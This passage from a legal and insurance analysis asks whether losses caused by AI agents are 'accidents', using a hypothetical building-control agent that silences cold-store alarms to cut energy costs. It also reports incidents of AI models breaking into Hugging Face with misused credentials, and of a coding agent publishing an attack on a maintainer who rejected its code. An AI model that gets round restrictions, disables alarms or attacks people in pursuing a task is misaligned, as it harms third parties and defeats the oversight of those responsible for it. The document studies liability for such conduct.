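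*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares silent AI with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers realised that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, disabled some 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not exclude cyberattacks by name, so its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court rejected their argument in 2023, and the insurers still fighting the case settled in January 2024.

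The insurers in that case had to argue about the word "war" because their policies had no wording that fit better. Silent AI, where a policy doesn't mention AI at all, similarly leaves the parties arguing about the word "accident". American courts usually read unclear policy wording against the insurer that drafted it. This gives policyholders some help, but less when a state's courts have already interpreted the word many times, as California's have with "accident".

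### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional endorsements to its standard CGL form in January 2026. An endorsement is a page that changes the terms of the policy it is attached to. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives the descriptions supplied by ISO's parent company, Verisk:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI.
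- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

As a landlord, Millgate would need to check its policy for CG 40 47. Corvane might find either CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 in its policy, depending on how it insures the products it sells. CG 40 48 would not affect Ashby's claim, because spoiled medicines are property damage.

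Under CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the insurance does not cover injury or damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". The form defines this as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Verisk based the definition on ones used by government bodies and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents.

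AI exclusions get most of their breadth from the phrase "arising out of". American courts generally require only a loose causal connection, so an exclusion may apply even when AI is just one contributing factor, as *What construction companies should know*, a note from the broker Gallagher, warns. In *Mount Vernon Fire v. Creative Housing* (1996), the victim of an assault in a building sued its owner for carelessness. The owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. New York's highest court held that the exclusion applied because the victim would have had no claim but for the assault. The court saw no significant difference between "based on" and "arising out of".

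This exclusion defeats Millgate's best argument. Under *Ledesma*, the case of the construction company whose employee abused a student, Millgate could say that the agent's deliberate conduct was an accident from Millgate's standpoint. Even if that is right, the insurer can still say the damage arose out of generative AI, because Ashby would have no claim without the agent.

California law gives policyholders one way around an exclusion, which is to show that a separate, covered act of carelessness also caused the harm. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily, then drove off the road after jackrabbits while holding the gun. The car hit a bump, the gun went off, and the bullet paralysed a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the state's Supreme Court held that he was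 covered because filing the trigger was careless whether or not anyone was driving. Millgate could use this argument only if it had made a separate mistake besides giving the agent too much control, such as letting the cold store's insulation rot so that the medicines warmed up in an hour instead of a night.

The definition is the weaker part of the exclusion. If Corvane built its agent on a language model, the agent plainly fits. If the agent is instead a smaller neural network that reads temperatures and prices and sends out switch settings, Corvane would argue that it creates no content, while its insurer would argue that a command to a refrigerator is a "response". Corvane probably has the better argument, given the word "generative" and courts' tendency to read exclusions narrowly, but the outcome is uncertain.

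So two agents could silence the same alarm for the same reason, and the exclusion would apply to only one. The exclusion can also apply to losses in which no system pursued a goal. If Millgate's plumber asked a chatbot how to drain a boiler, followed its wrong answer and flooded a floor, most courts would call the flood an accident, but the insurer could still refuse to pay.

### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

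Some insurers have gone further than ISO. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that excludes any claim "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The phrase "in any way involving" may not require a causal connection. But the clause applies only to the policyholder's own use, and ISO's exclusion has no such limit. If a contractor's AI agent had switched off the cold store, Millgate might therefore do better under this clause than under ISO's, even though this one looks broader.

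The insurer W.R. Berkley has what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. It excludes claims attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to sample wording in *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a talk by the law firm DAC Beachcroft to the Lloyd's insurance market. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* explains that Berkley designed it for policies that protect directors, pension trustees and providers of professional services. It would therefore not normally affect a claim for spoiled medicines, but it would matter to Corvane if Millgate sued for lost rent, because a software company usually insures that sort of claim under an errors and omissions (E&O) policy. An E&O policy that excluded the development of AI would give an AI developer very little cover.

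The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) calls Berkley's definition of AI extraordinarily broad. The definition covers any machine-based system that works out its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase borrowed from government definitions. An objective that an agent learned by mistake is presumably implicit, so Berkley would not need to find out whether Corvane had chosen a harmful target or its training had produced the wrong one.

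It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. InterWest Insurance Services' *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies*, a broker's blog post, says that regulators in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland have approved the new exclusions. It also says that roughly 86% of American property and casualty policies contain some ISO wording, which indicates how widely the exclusions could spread but not how many policies already include them. In May, The Legal Intelligencer noted that some insurers had not adopted them. By August, Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) cites the industry's heavy reliance on ISO forms as a reason to expect wide use.

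Professional liability insurers seem to be further along in this change. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers moved from policies that didn't mention AI to ones with either express cover or absolute exclusions. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government should help build a market for AI insurance, because businesses will adopt AI faster if they can insure it.

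### When is an agent's mistake a cyber event?

A company that loses its general liability cover for AI might look to its cyber policy. These policies typically pay for the policyholder's own costs, such as lost income and restoring its systems, as well as legal costs. Most require a security event, such as someone getting into a system without permission, and they don't usually depend on the word "accident".

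An AI agent can do a great deal of damage, much like a hack, even when it has permission to be in a company's network. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

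*Universal American v. National Union* (2015) concerned a health insurer that had lost more than $18 million to doctors and others who billed it for treatment they never gave. Its policy covered losses from the "fraudulent entry" of data into its computers. New York's highest court held that this phrase covered break-ins by people such as hackers, but not false information from authorized users. An insurer could similarly argue that the phrase doesn't cover losses caused by an AI agent that misused a valid password.

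The policyholder can point out that cyber policies commonly cover data theft by employees, and that such employees often have valid passwords too. Much will depend on whether the policy refers only to unauthorised access or also to unauthorised *use*, and on whether it requires that a person carried out the act.

A break-in from outside is easier to classify. Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents permission to enter its systems in July, so for Hugging Face this was an ordinary security event, except that the intruders were AI agents. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) asked whether cyber insurers would treat an intrusion by a model as a traditional cyber event, partly because Clyde & Co understood that nobody had extracted any data. OpenAI later reported that files had been copied, which makes the case look much more traditional.

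Three insurers told Reuters how they were responding, though none gave new policy wording. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy language as AI became able to carry out attacks by itself. Serene Davis of QBE said losses remain covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". A Beazley spokesperson said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that Beazley was developing new cover. QBE's statement is reassuring for Hugging Face, but less so for the company whose own agent misbehaved, because that company may not have had a conventional incident.

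Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh thought underwriters wanted to keep covering these events, and insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. But Reuters also reported talk of exclusions for particular cases in parts of the industry, though not from MSIG, QBE or Beazley. One such case is an agent that makes a costly decision while acting as designed, which some insurers may treat as a non-cyber event.

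That resembles the reasoning in the Meta ruling, where harm from a design that succeeded was not an accident. The two differ when the design fails. A mislearned target gives Corvane a good argument that the loss was accidental, but it doesn't make the loss a security event, because nobody broke into Millgate's building system. Some cyber policies also cover system failures that involve no attack, but Millgate's system ran normally all night. Most cyber policies also exclude damage to physical goods.

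### Policies written for AI

The newest policies explicitly cover failures of the AI itself. Reuters lists Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies that cover risks such as underperforming models, false information produced by models, and intellectual property infringement.

Under cover for underperformance, the insurer and the customer agree how to measure the model and what level it should reach, and the insurer pays if it falls short. When Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's in 2025, the *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. Armilla tests the model beforehand to estimate how likely it is to get worse. Munich Re has sold a similar product since 2018 that backs the performance guarantees AI developers give their customers. In 2024, AXA XL introduced an addition to its cyber policy for companies that build their own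 generative AI. The addition covers risks such as deliberate corruption of training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, and focuses less on how well the model performs.

Whether a performance policy would help with the cold store depends on what Corvane promised. Suppose it guaranteed that every store would stay below 8°C for 99.9% of the hours in a year. That allows just under nine warm hours, so one ten-hour night would breach the guarantee. The insurer would then have to pay, regardless of whether anyone intended or expected the failure. It might not pay $2 million, though, because this kind of guarantee often provides a refund or a fixed sum, and Ashby's medicines could cost far more than Millgate's subscription.

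If Corvane had guaranteed only a 15% cut in the electricity bill, performance cover would not have paid for the spoiled medicines, because the agent was comfortably meeting that guarantee. A developer that forgot store temperature when scoring the agent could easily forget it again when choosing what to insure, so performance cover is least useful for harmful targets. It is much more useful for mislearned targets, provided somebody measures what the developer really wanted.

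Other insurers add express cover for AI to standard liability policies. CFC has done this in its technology E&O, professional liability and cyber policies, according to Rosanes. An insurer that has agreed in writing to cover AI errors can hardly refuse a claim because an AI was involved. AIUC combines insurance with certification, and tests agents against a standard it publishes. The tests give insurers some information about a risk with almost no claims history, and show developers what to fix. Advertised limits for AI policies have mostly been in the tens of millions of dollars or less, which is enough to cover a loss at a single cold store.

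These changes don't remove the requirement that a loss be fortuitous. California's rule against insuring wilful acts applies to every kind of policy. If Corvane disclosed that its engineers had seen the agent silence alarms, a new insurer might exclude losses caused by silenced alarms, or charge a high premium to cover them.

### One flaw, many claims

The worry insurers raise most often is that one model could cause losses at many companies at once, which is a separate issue from the meaning of "accident". Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that such events were one focus of the exclusions under discussion for cyber policies.

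Suppose again that each of Corvane's 200 buildings has a 4% chance a year of losing $2 million of stock. The average yearly loss is $16 million, and if the buildings fail independently, the total will rarely be far from that. An insurer with $40 million in hand would then run short less than once in a thousand years.

But all 200 buildings run the same agent. If there is a 4% chance each year of a faulty update that makes every copy silence its alarm on the same night, the average annual loss is still $16 million. The insurer now pays nothing in 24 years out of 25 and $400 million in the other, when its $40 million would cover a tenth of the claims.

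Real cases lie somewhere in between. If n buildings each have losses with standard deviation σ (a measure of how much they vary from year to year), and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here σ is about $390,000. The total varies by about $5.5 million with no correlation, and by about $25 million with a correlation of only 0.1. Insurers normally reduce this variation relative to premiums by insuring more buildings, but that helps much less when losses are correlated. Spreading their business across several developers won't fully solve the problem either if models from different companies tend to misbehave in similar ways, as researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found.

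In November 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used an AI agent, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

The word "accident" still affects how much the insurer pays, because a CGL policy limits payment for each occurrence, and the policyholder's deductible often applies to each occurrence too. Corvane and its insurer would have to decide whether 200 spoiled cold stores were 200 accidents or one accident caused by one update. Many American courts count causes, which would make it one accident. That could leave Corvane with a single limit to share among 200 claimants.

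### What the developers disclose

The largest developers have had trouble buying enough cover. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. All the sources agreed that the amount fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus dated 26 October, with the American securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) that the company warns in the prospectus that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage". One insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to the summary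 in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Companies list almost every conceivable danger in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is consistent with what Kalinich said from the insurers' side, and some of the other disclosures are about money already spent. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, and that it has given some indemnities (promises to bear someone else's loss) with no cap. Without a cap, the developer could owe more than any policy would pay, and if one fault affected many customers, several of them might claim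 at once.

### The cold store under the old and new wordings

The table is based on the original facts, in which the agent silenced the alarms to meet a legitimate target. It also assumes that nobody at Millgate or Corvane knew the agent could silence them.

| Policy wording | What the parties would argue about | Does "accident" matter? |
|---|---|---|
| CGL policy with no AI clause | Whether the loss was an accident under the state's test | Yes |
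| CGL policy with CG 40 47 | Whether the agent can "create content or responses" | Only if the agent falls outside the definition |
| Exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's generative AI | Whether the agent is generative, and whether the policyholder used it | Only if the exclusion doesn't apply |
| E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion, if Millgate sues Corvane for lost rent | Very little, since Corvane developed an AI system | No |
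| Cyber policy | Whether there was a security event, and whether spoiled goods are covered at all | No |
| Performance policy | Whether the agent missed the level that Corvane guaranteed | No |

Disputes over the old wording would continue even if insurers switched to the new wordings quickly, because an occurrence-based CGL policy applies to damage that happens while it is in force, whenever the claim arrives. If Ashby's medicines spoiled in December 2025, the policy for that year would govern the claim, even if Ashby didn't sue until 2027 and Millgate's insurer had added CG 40 47 by then. Millgate would be in a better position if the 2025 policy didn't mention AI.

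## Which liability rules make the accident question matter less?

A performance policy pays Millgate when the agent performs below a guaranteed level, whether or not the failure was an accident. Similarly, some liability rules would let a victim such as Ashby recover without showing that anyone intended the loss or should have foreseen it. Ashby would still have to prove the rest of the claim.

### California's AB 316

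AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, changes the least. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking mainly of chatbots. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

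The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. Defendants keep their other defences, so Ashby would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants may also present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity".

California juries can assign shares of the blame to people who are not in court, and in injury cases each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 60% of the blame to an AI agent, which has no money, the victim would lose 60% of those damages. Because AB 316 refers to other people's fault, Corvane and Millgate can blame each other, but it would be very hard for either to blame the agent.

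### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a small category whose usual example is blasting with explosives. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

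If Millgate had installed the one safeguard that was worth its cost and the medicines had spoiled anyway, Ashby would lose a claim against Millgate in negligence but win one under strict liability.

Strict liability still requires that the activity's general danger be foreseeable and that the harm come from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes people consider blasting dangerous.

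The Duke law professor Keith Porcaro argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI belongs in this category ("ultrahazardous" is an older name for it). The article appeared eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Porcaro cites developers' own reports that their models are getting better at hacking and that the guardrails are imperfect. If some risk to other people's computers remains whatever a developer does, Porcaro argues, the law should treat it like the risk from dynamite. A court could hold the company hosting a model and the company using it jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the whole loss from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer would have done.

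Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, holds a similar view. The software developer Laurie Voss (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that Weil would add frontier AI development to a list that includes blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. He would also require developers to carry insurance from the moment they start using a model internally, which would cover unreleased models like the main one in the break-in.

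The most serious difficulty for both is that reasonable care might have prevented the incidents they address. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the railway sued the chemical's manufacturer for nearly $1 million in clean-up costs. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because somebody had caused the leak by being careless with the car, and negligence law can deal with carelessness.

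The OpenAI case is a poor example of a danger that remains despite reasonable care, because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. Porcaro cites the same fact in calling the case "a perfect example". OpenAI's decision to resume its tests and Anthropic's unchecked internet connection would both help a claimant prove negligence. Better evidence for Porcaro's position is that nobody has found a way to train the behaviour out completely, and that instructions do not reliably prevent it.

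### Is AI in common use?

Section 20's other requirement, that the activity not be in common usage, also gives defendants a good argument. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but drivers are liable only for negligence, partly because nearly everyone drives. An activity can be in common usage even if only a few companies carry it on. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of electric wires and gas mains, which one company may operate but which reach most homes. Many people now use AI at work or on their phones, mostly without hurting anyone, so a developer could argue that providing AI is much more like supplying gas than like blasting.

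The claimant can respond by describing the activity more narrowly. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, and even fewer run hundreds of agents through hacking exercises with the safety filters off. A court that accepted this description could impose strict liability on those exercises without affecting people who use a chatbot to write emails. This seems the most promising version of the argument, though a narrower description covers fewer victims.

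Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, not financial loss or data theft. He thinks they might extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage.

The current doctrine fits neither of the main examples. Hugging Face was the victim of an unusual and risky activity but suffered no physical harm. Ashby was physically harmed but would probably lose on this theory against both Corvane and Millgate. A court is unlikely to find that cutting a building's electricity bill is abnormally dangerous, particularly when a lock on the alarm controls would have removed most of the danger.

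A legislature could avoid these difficulties by writing its own rule. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a model bill for American states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms. Victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control", and would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that few other industries could cause a mass catastrophe while facing so little accountability.

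Limiting the bill to catastrophes answers the objection that AI is mostly harmless, since harmless uses would never lead to a claim. But the bill would then do little for ordinary victims, because a loss such as $2 million of spoiled medicine would not be considered a catastrophe.

### Dangerous animals

Animals pursue goals that nobody gave them, and courts handled cases about the harm they caused for centuries before computers existed. Alexander and colleagues list strict liability for owned animals alongside product liability.

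The keeper of a wild animal is liable for harm it causes, whether or not anyone was careless and whatever the animal's motive. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a dog ran barking at a line of circus elephants, and one elephant chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer inside. The judge thought this tame elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a species count as dangerous.

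Under section 23 of the Restatement (Third), the owner of a dog, horse or other domestic animal is strictly liable for harm that results from the animal's dangerous tendencies if those tendencies are abnormal for its category and the owner knew or had reason to know of them. Lawyers sometimes call this the one-bite rule, since an owner usually learns from a first bite that a dog is dangerous, though a growl or a lunge may be enough.

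The best argument for borrowing this rule is that it depends on facts a claimant can find out. Ashby would not need to know what the agent had learned in training or whether Corvane had designed it badly. A test report showing that the agent had silenced an alarm would count as the first bite. After that, Corvane would have to pay however carefully it had tried to control the agent.

But getting round a restriction may not count as "abnormal" behaviour. Agents from several developers do this when restrictions block their tasks, so if the category is "AI agents", section 23 would not apply. The more common the problem was, the weaker Ashby's claim would be. Ashby could reply that the proper category is building-control equipment, which does not normally switch off its own alarms. Alternatively, a court could treat agents as it treats elephants, but it would then have to decide that the whole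 category is dangerous, which raises the same objections as section 20.

In English law, the Animals Act 1971 can make the keeper of a domestic animal strictly liable for behaviour that is normal for the species, provided the species shows it only at particular times or in particular circumstances and the keeper knows this. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses so badly that they broke out of their field at night and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and seriously injured the driver. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, although any horse might bolt when it panics and the owners had not been careless about the fencing. By analogy, a defendant could be strictly liable when an AI agent gets round a restriction, even if most agents do the same, provided they do so only in particular circumstances, such as when something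 obstructs their task, and the defendant knew this.

In the cold store case, the rule would make Corvane liable only if Corvane counted as the agent's keeper. Breeders are not normally liable for dogs they have sold. If Corvane runs the agent on its own servers and can change or stop it at any time, it looks more like a keeper who has hired out a horse. If the agent runs on a computer in Millgate's basement, Millgate looks like the keeper, and Ashby's claim would fail because nobody at Millgate knew what the agent did to alarms.

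Courts have not applied any of these rules to software, and the analogy between animals and AI agents has a weakness regardless of who is treated as the keeper. A developer's training choices shape what an agent does, whereas nobody designs a horse's tendency to bolt. It would be strange to excuse a developer because it did not know about a tendency it produced, so "had reason to know" is the better standard for developers.

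### Is a disobedient agent still doing its job?

Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's tort even if it hired and supervised its staff carefully. The victim has to prove that the employee committed the tort within the scope of the job. If courts treated AI agents as employees for this purpose, a company could be liable even if nobody there intended or foresaw the harm.

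An employer can be liable for an act it told its employee not to do. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the other bus. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. It was still liable, because the driver had been trying to get passengers for it. Otherwise, any employer could have escaped liability by giving its staff written instructions not to do anything wrong.

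This rule fits the cold store case well. The agent touched the alarms to cut the electricity bill, which was its job, and that would be true even if Millgate had told it in writing never to touch an alarm. It also wouldn't matter much whether the agent had learned the wrong target, because an employee who misunderstands the job is still doing it.

Voss reports that Weil illustrates the limit with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles people too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Voss describes OpenAI's models as pursuing exactly the goal OpenAI had set, by means it had forbidden. That makes them more like the rough bouncer, although the answers they stole didn't benefit OpenAI.

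Some cases fall in between. Yao describes a February 2026 incident in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, submit code, reply to people and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. The agent's job included blogging but presumably not attacking a critic.

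Yao compares an agent that changes its own subgoals without checking with the user to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for departing from the employer's business. An employer is not usually liable for a frolic, so the comparison would tend to protect the user. Yao also links such cases to strict product liability, under which the victim could sue the developer instead.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), Judge Henry Friendly applied a test for employer liability that does not depend on what the employee was trying to do. A drunken sailor, returning at night to a Coast Guard ship in a Brooklyn drydock, turned some wheels on the drydock wall. Water came in, and the ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. Although the sailor was not serving any purpose of the Coast Guard's, Friendly held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going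 was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew on the ship. A court applying this test to an AI agent could ask whether getting around restrictions is a characteristic risk of running agents, without having to ask whom the agent was trying to benefit. By late 2026, there was strong evidence that it is such a risk.

The employer is harder to identify. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane together with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. Under the contract, the driver was to be the hirer's employee. The House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable, because the hirer told the driver what to lift but could not tell him how to work the crane. Millgate is in much the same position as the hirer, because it told the agent to cut costs but Corvane's training determined how the agent did so. On this reasoning Corvane would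 be the employer, and a clause in its contract making Millgate responsible would not necessarily defeat Ashby's claim.

The argument for vicarious liability is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing a caretaker with software. The objection is that an employer is liable because its employee committed a tort, and the law does not recognise an AI agent as capable of committing one. Voss reports that Weil considers this route unavailable for that reason. Voss finds more promise in a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to treat AI systems as agents without making them legal persons and to attribute their actions to the people behind them, but notes that the necessary laws do not exist.

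### Judging the AI as if a person had acted

A bill introduced in the Rhode Island Senate in 2025 would have courts judge an AI system's conduct as if it were a human's. If the conduct would have been wrongful for a human, the developer could be liable, even if the developer had been careful.

The test is easy to apply to a break-in, since a person who used stolen credentials to copy files from Hugging Face would clearly have acted wrongfully. It is only slightly harder to apply to the cold store. A caretaker who switched off a refrigerator full of medicine and then disconnected its alarm would be at least negligent, so Ashby would have a good claim against Corvane. Ashby would not have to show what Corvane's engineers knew or which of the three routes led to the harm.

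This approach has an advantage over section 20. A court would not have to decide whether AI in general is dangerous or in common use, because no one would be liable if the agent behaved as a decent employee would have. This is also fairer to developers, who would not pay for harm that even a careful person in the agent's place might have caused.

Foreseeability would still matter, but a jury would judge it by what a reasonable person who knew what the agent knew would have expected. A reasonable caretaker, for example, knows that medicines spoil. The comparison is harder where agents are unlike people, since no human reads thousands of pages in a minute or works in an environment that might be a simulation. A driverless car that crashes less often than people do might still occasionally crash in ways that a person never would. Its developer would then be liable for those crashes, with no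 reduction for the crashes the car had prevented.

The bill did not pass in 2025, and there is no sign that Rhode Island has enacted it since.

Congress is considering the SAFE AI Act, which may go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies’ systems". The announcement mentions civil penalties, which go to the government, but not compensation for hacked companies.

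The three released the text of a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that said it never meant such an action to happen would be confirming one of the conditions for its liability. The July break-in closely fits this rule, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI called its models' actions unintended.

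How much the rule would help victims depends on details that could still change, such as whether it covers purely financial loss and whether a careful developer has any defence. Supporters can argue that a third party like Hugging Face never agreed to the risk and had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. Opponents can argue that "unintended" is very broad, since almost everything that goes wrong with a product is unintended.

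The draft has not yet been formally introduced as a bill, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it passed quickly, victims would rely on state law until well into 2028. The sponsors intend the Act as a minimum that states could exceed.

States could also make the developer's state of mind matter more than it does now. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill from February, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A victim who could prove only carelessness would recover nothing from that developer for such a harm.

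### Making the insurer pay first

Even if a victim wins under one of these rules, the developer may be unable to pay, and its insurer can still argue that the harm was not an accident. Britain has dealt with both problems for self-driving vehicles. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is directly liable to anyone who suffers damage. The victim has to prove the accident, the damage and the causal link, but not a defect, negligence or a foreseeable error. The insurer can be liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident.

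The insurer cannot avoid this liability through its policy wording, with limited exceptions. It can refuse to pay an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew or should have known was critical to safety. Even in those cases, it must pay an injured stranger, but it can then try to recover the money from the insured person.

If the woman whom the Cruise taxi dragged in San Francisco had been hurt in the same way in London by a vehicle the Act covered, she could have claimed from the taxi's insurer without learning why the software had misread the crash. She would have lost part of her compensation only if she had been partly at fault. To weigh her fault against the vehicle's behaviour, a court would treat that behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault, a fiction rather like Rhode Island's.

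The Act still contains the word "accident", and does not define it beyond saying that one accident can include several connected ones. If a car purposefully mounted the pavement to get past a traffic jam and hit someone there, an insurer that denied this was an accident would probably lose. In *Chief Constable of West Midlands Police v Billingham* (1979), a man deliberately set an empty police car rolling down a hill. The High Court held that there had been an "accident" under the road traffic legislation of the time, because an ordinary person would say so. Parliament also wrote the 2018 Act to get victims paid quickly, so a judge would have little reason to read "accident" as narrowly as a California court reads it in a liability policy.

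Part 1 of the Act has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and the list stayed empty for years. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a fuller authorisation system, which the government says it plans to complete in the second half of 2027.

The scheme would be hard to extend to other AI agents. It works for cars because drivers already have to buy insurance and every car has a number plate. An agent that breaks into a computer carries no similar identifier, and Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents it was dealing with. Compulsory insurance of the kind Weil proposes would help only if victims could identify the developer to claim against and the policy had to cover what the agent did on purpose. The British Act also caps the payment for property damage in any one accident, currently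 at £1.2 million, and excludes goods that the vehicle is carrying for hire. If Ashby had sent its medicines out in a self-driving van that switched off its own refrigeration to save power, the Act would not have covered the medicines.

Once the insurer has paid the victim, section 5 lets it recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the vehicle's manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the victim, then has to prove negligence or a defect and argue about training records and what the engineers should have foreseen.

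## How does the classification change what developers spend on safety?

A vehicle maker that expects to repay the insurer has a reason to build a safer vehicle. Economists who study accident law are mainly interested in this effect. They look for rules that lead companies to spend the right amount on safety, which may be much less than they could spend.

Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, set out the approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to hold the "least-cost avoider" liable, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. In the cold store case that is probably Corvane, which could stop its agent silencing alarms in 200 buildings with one $40,000 change, while Millgate would have to spend $40,000 every year on a single building. Trout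 (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports a growing consensus that AI developers are usually in this position, though with many caveats. (Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which insures AI agents.)

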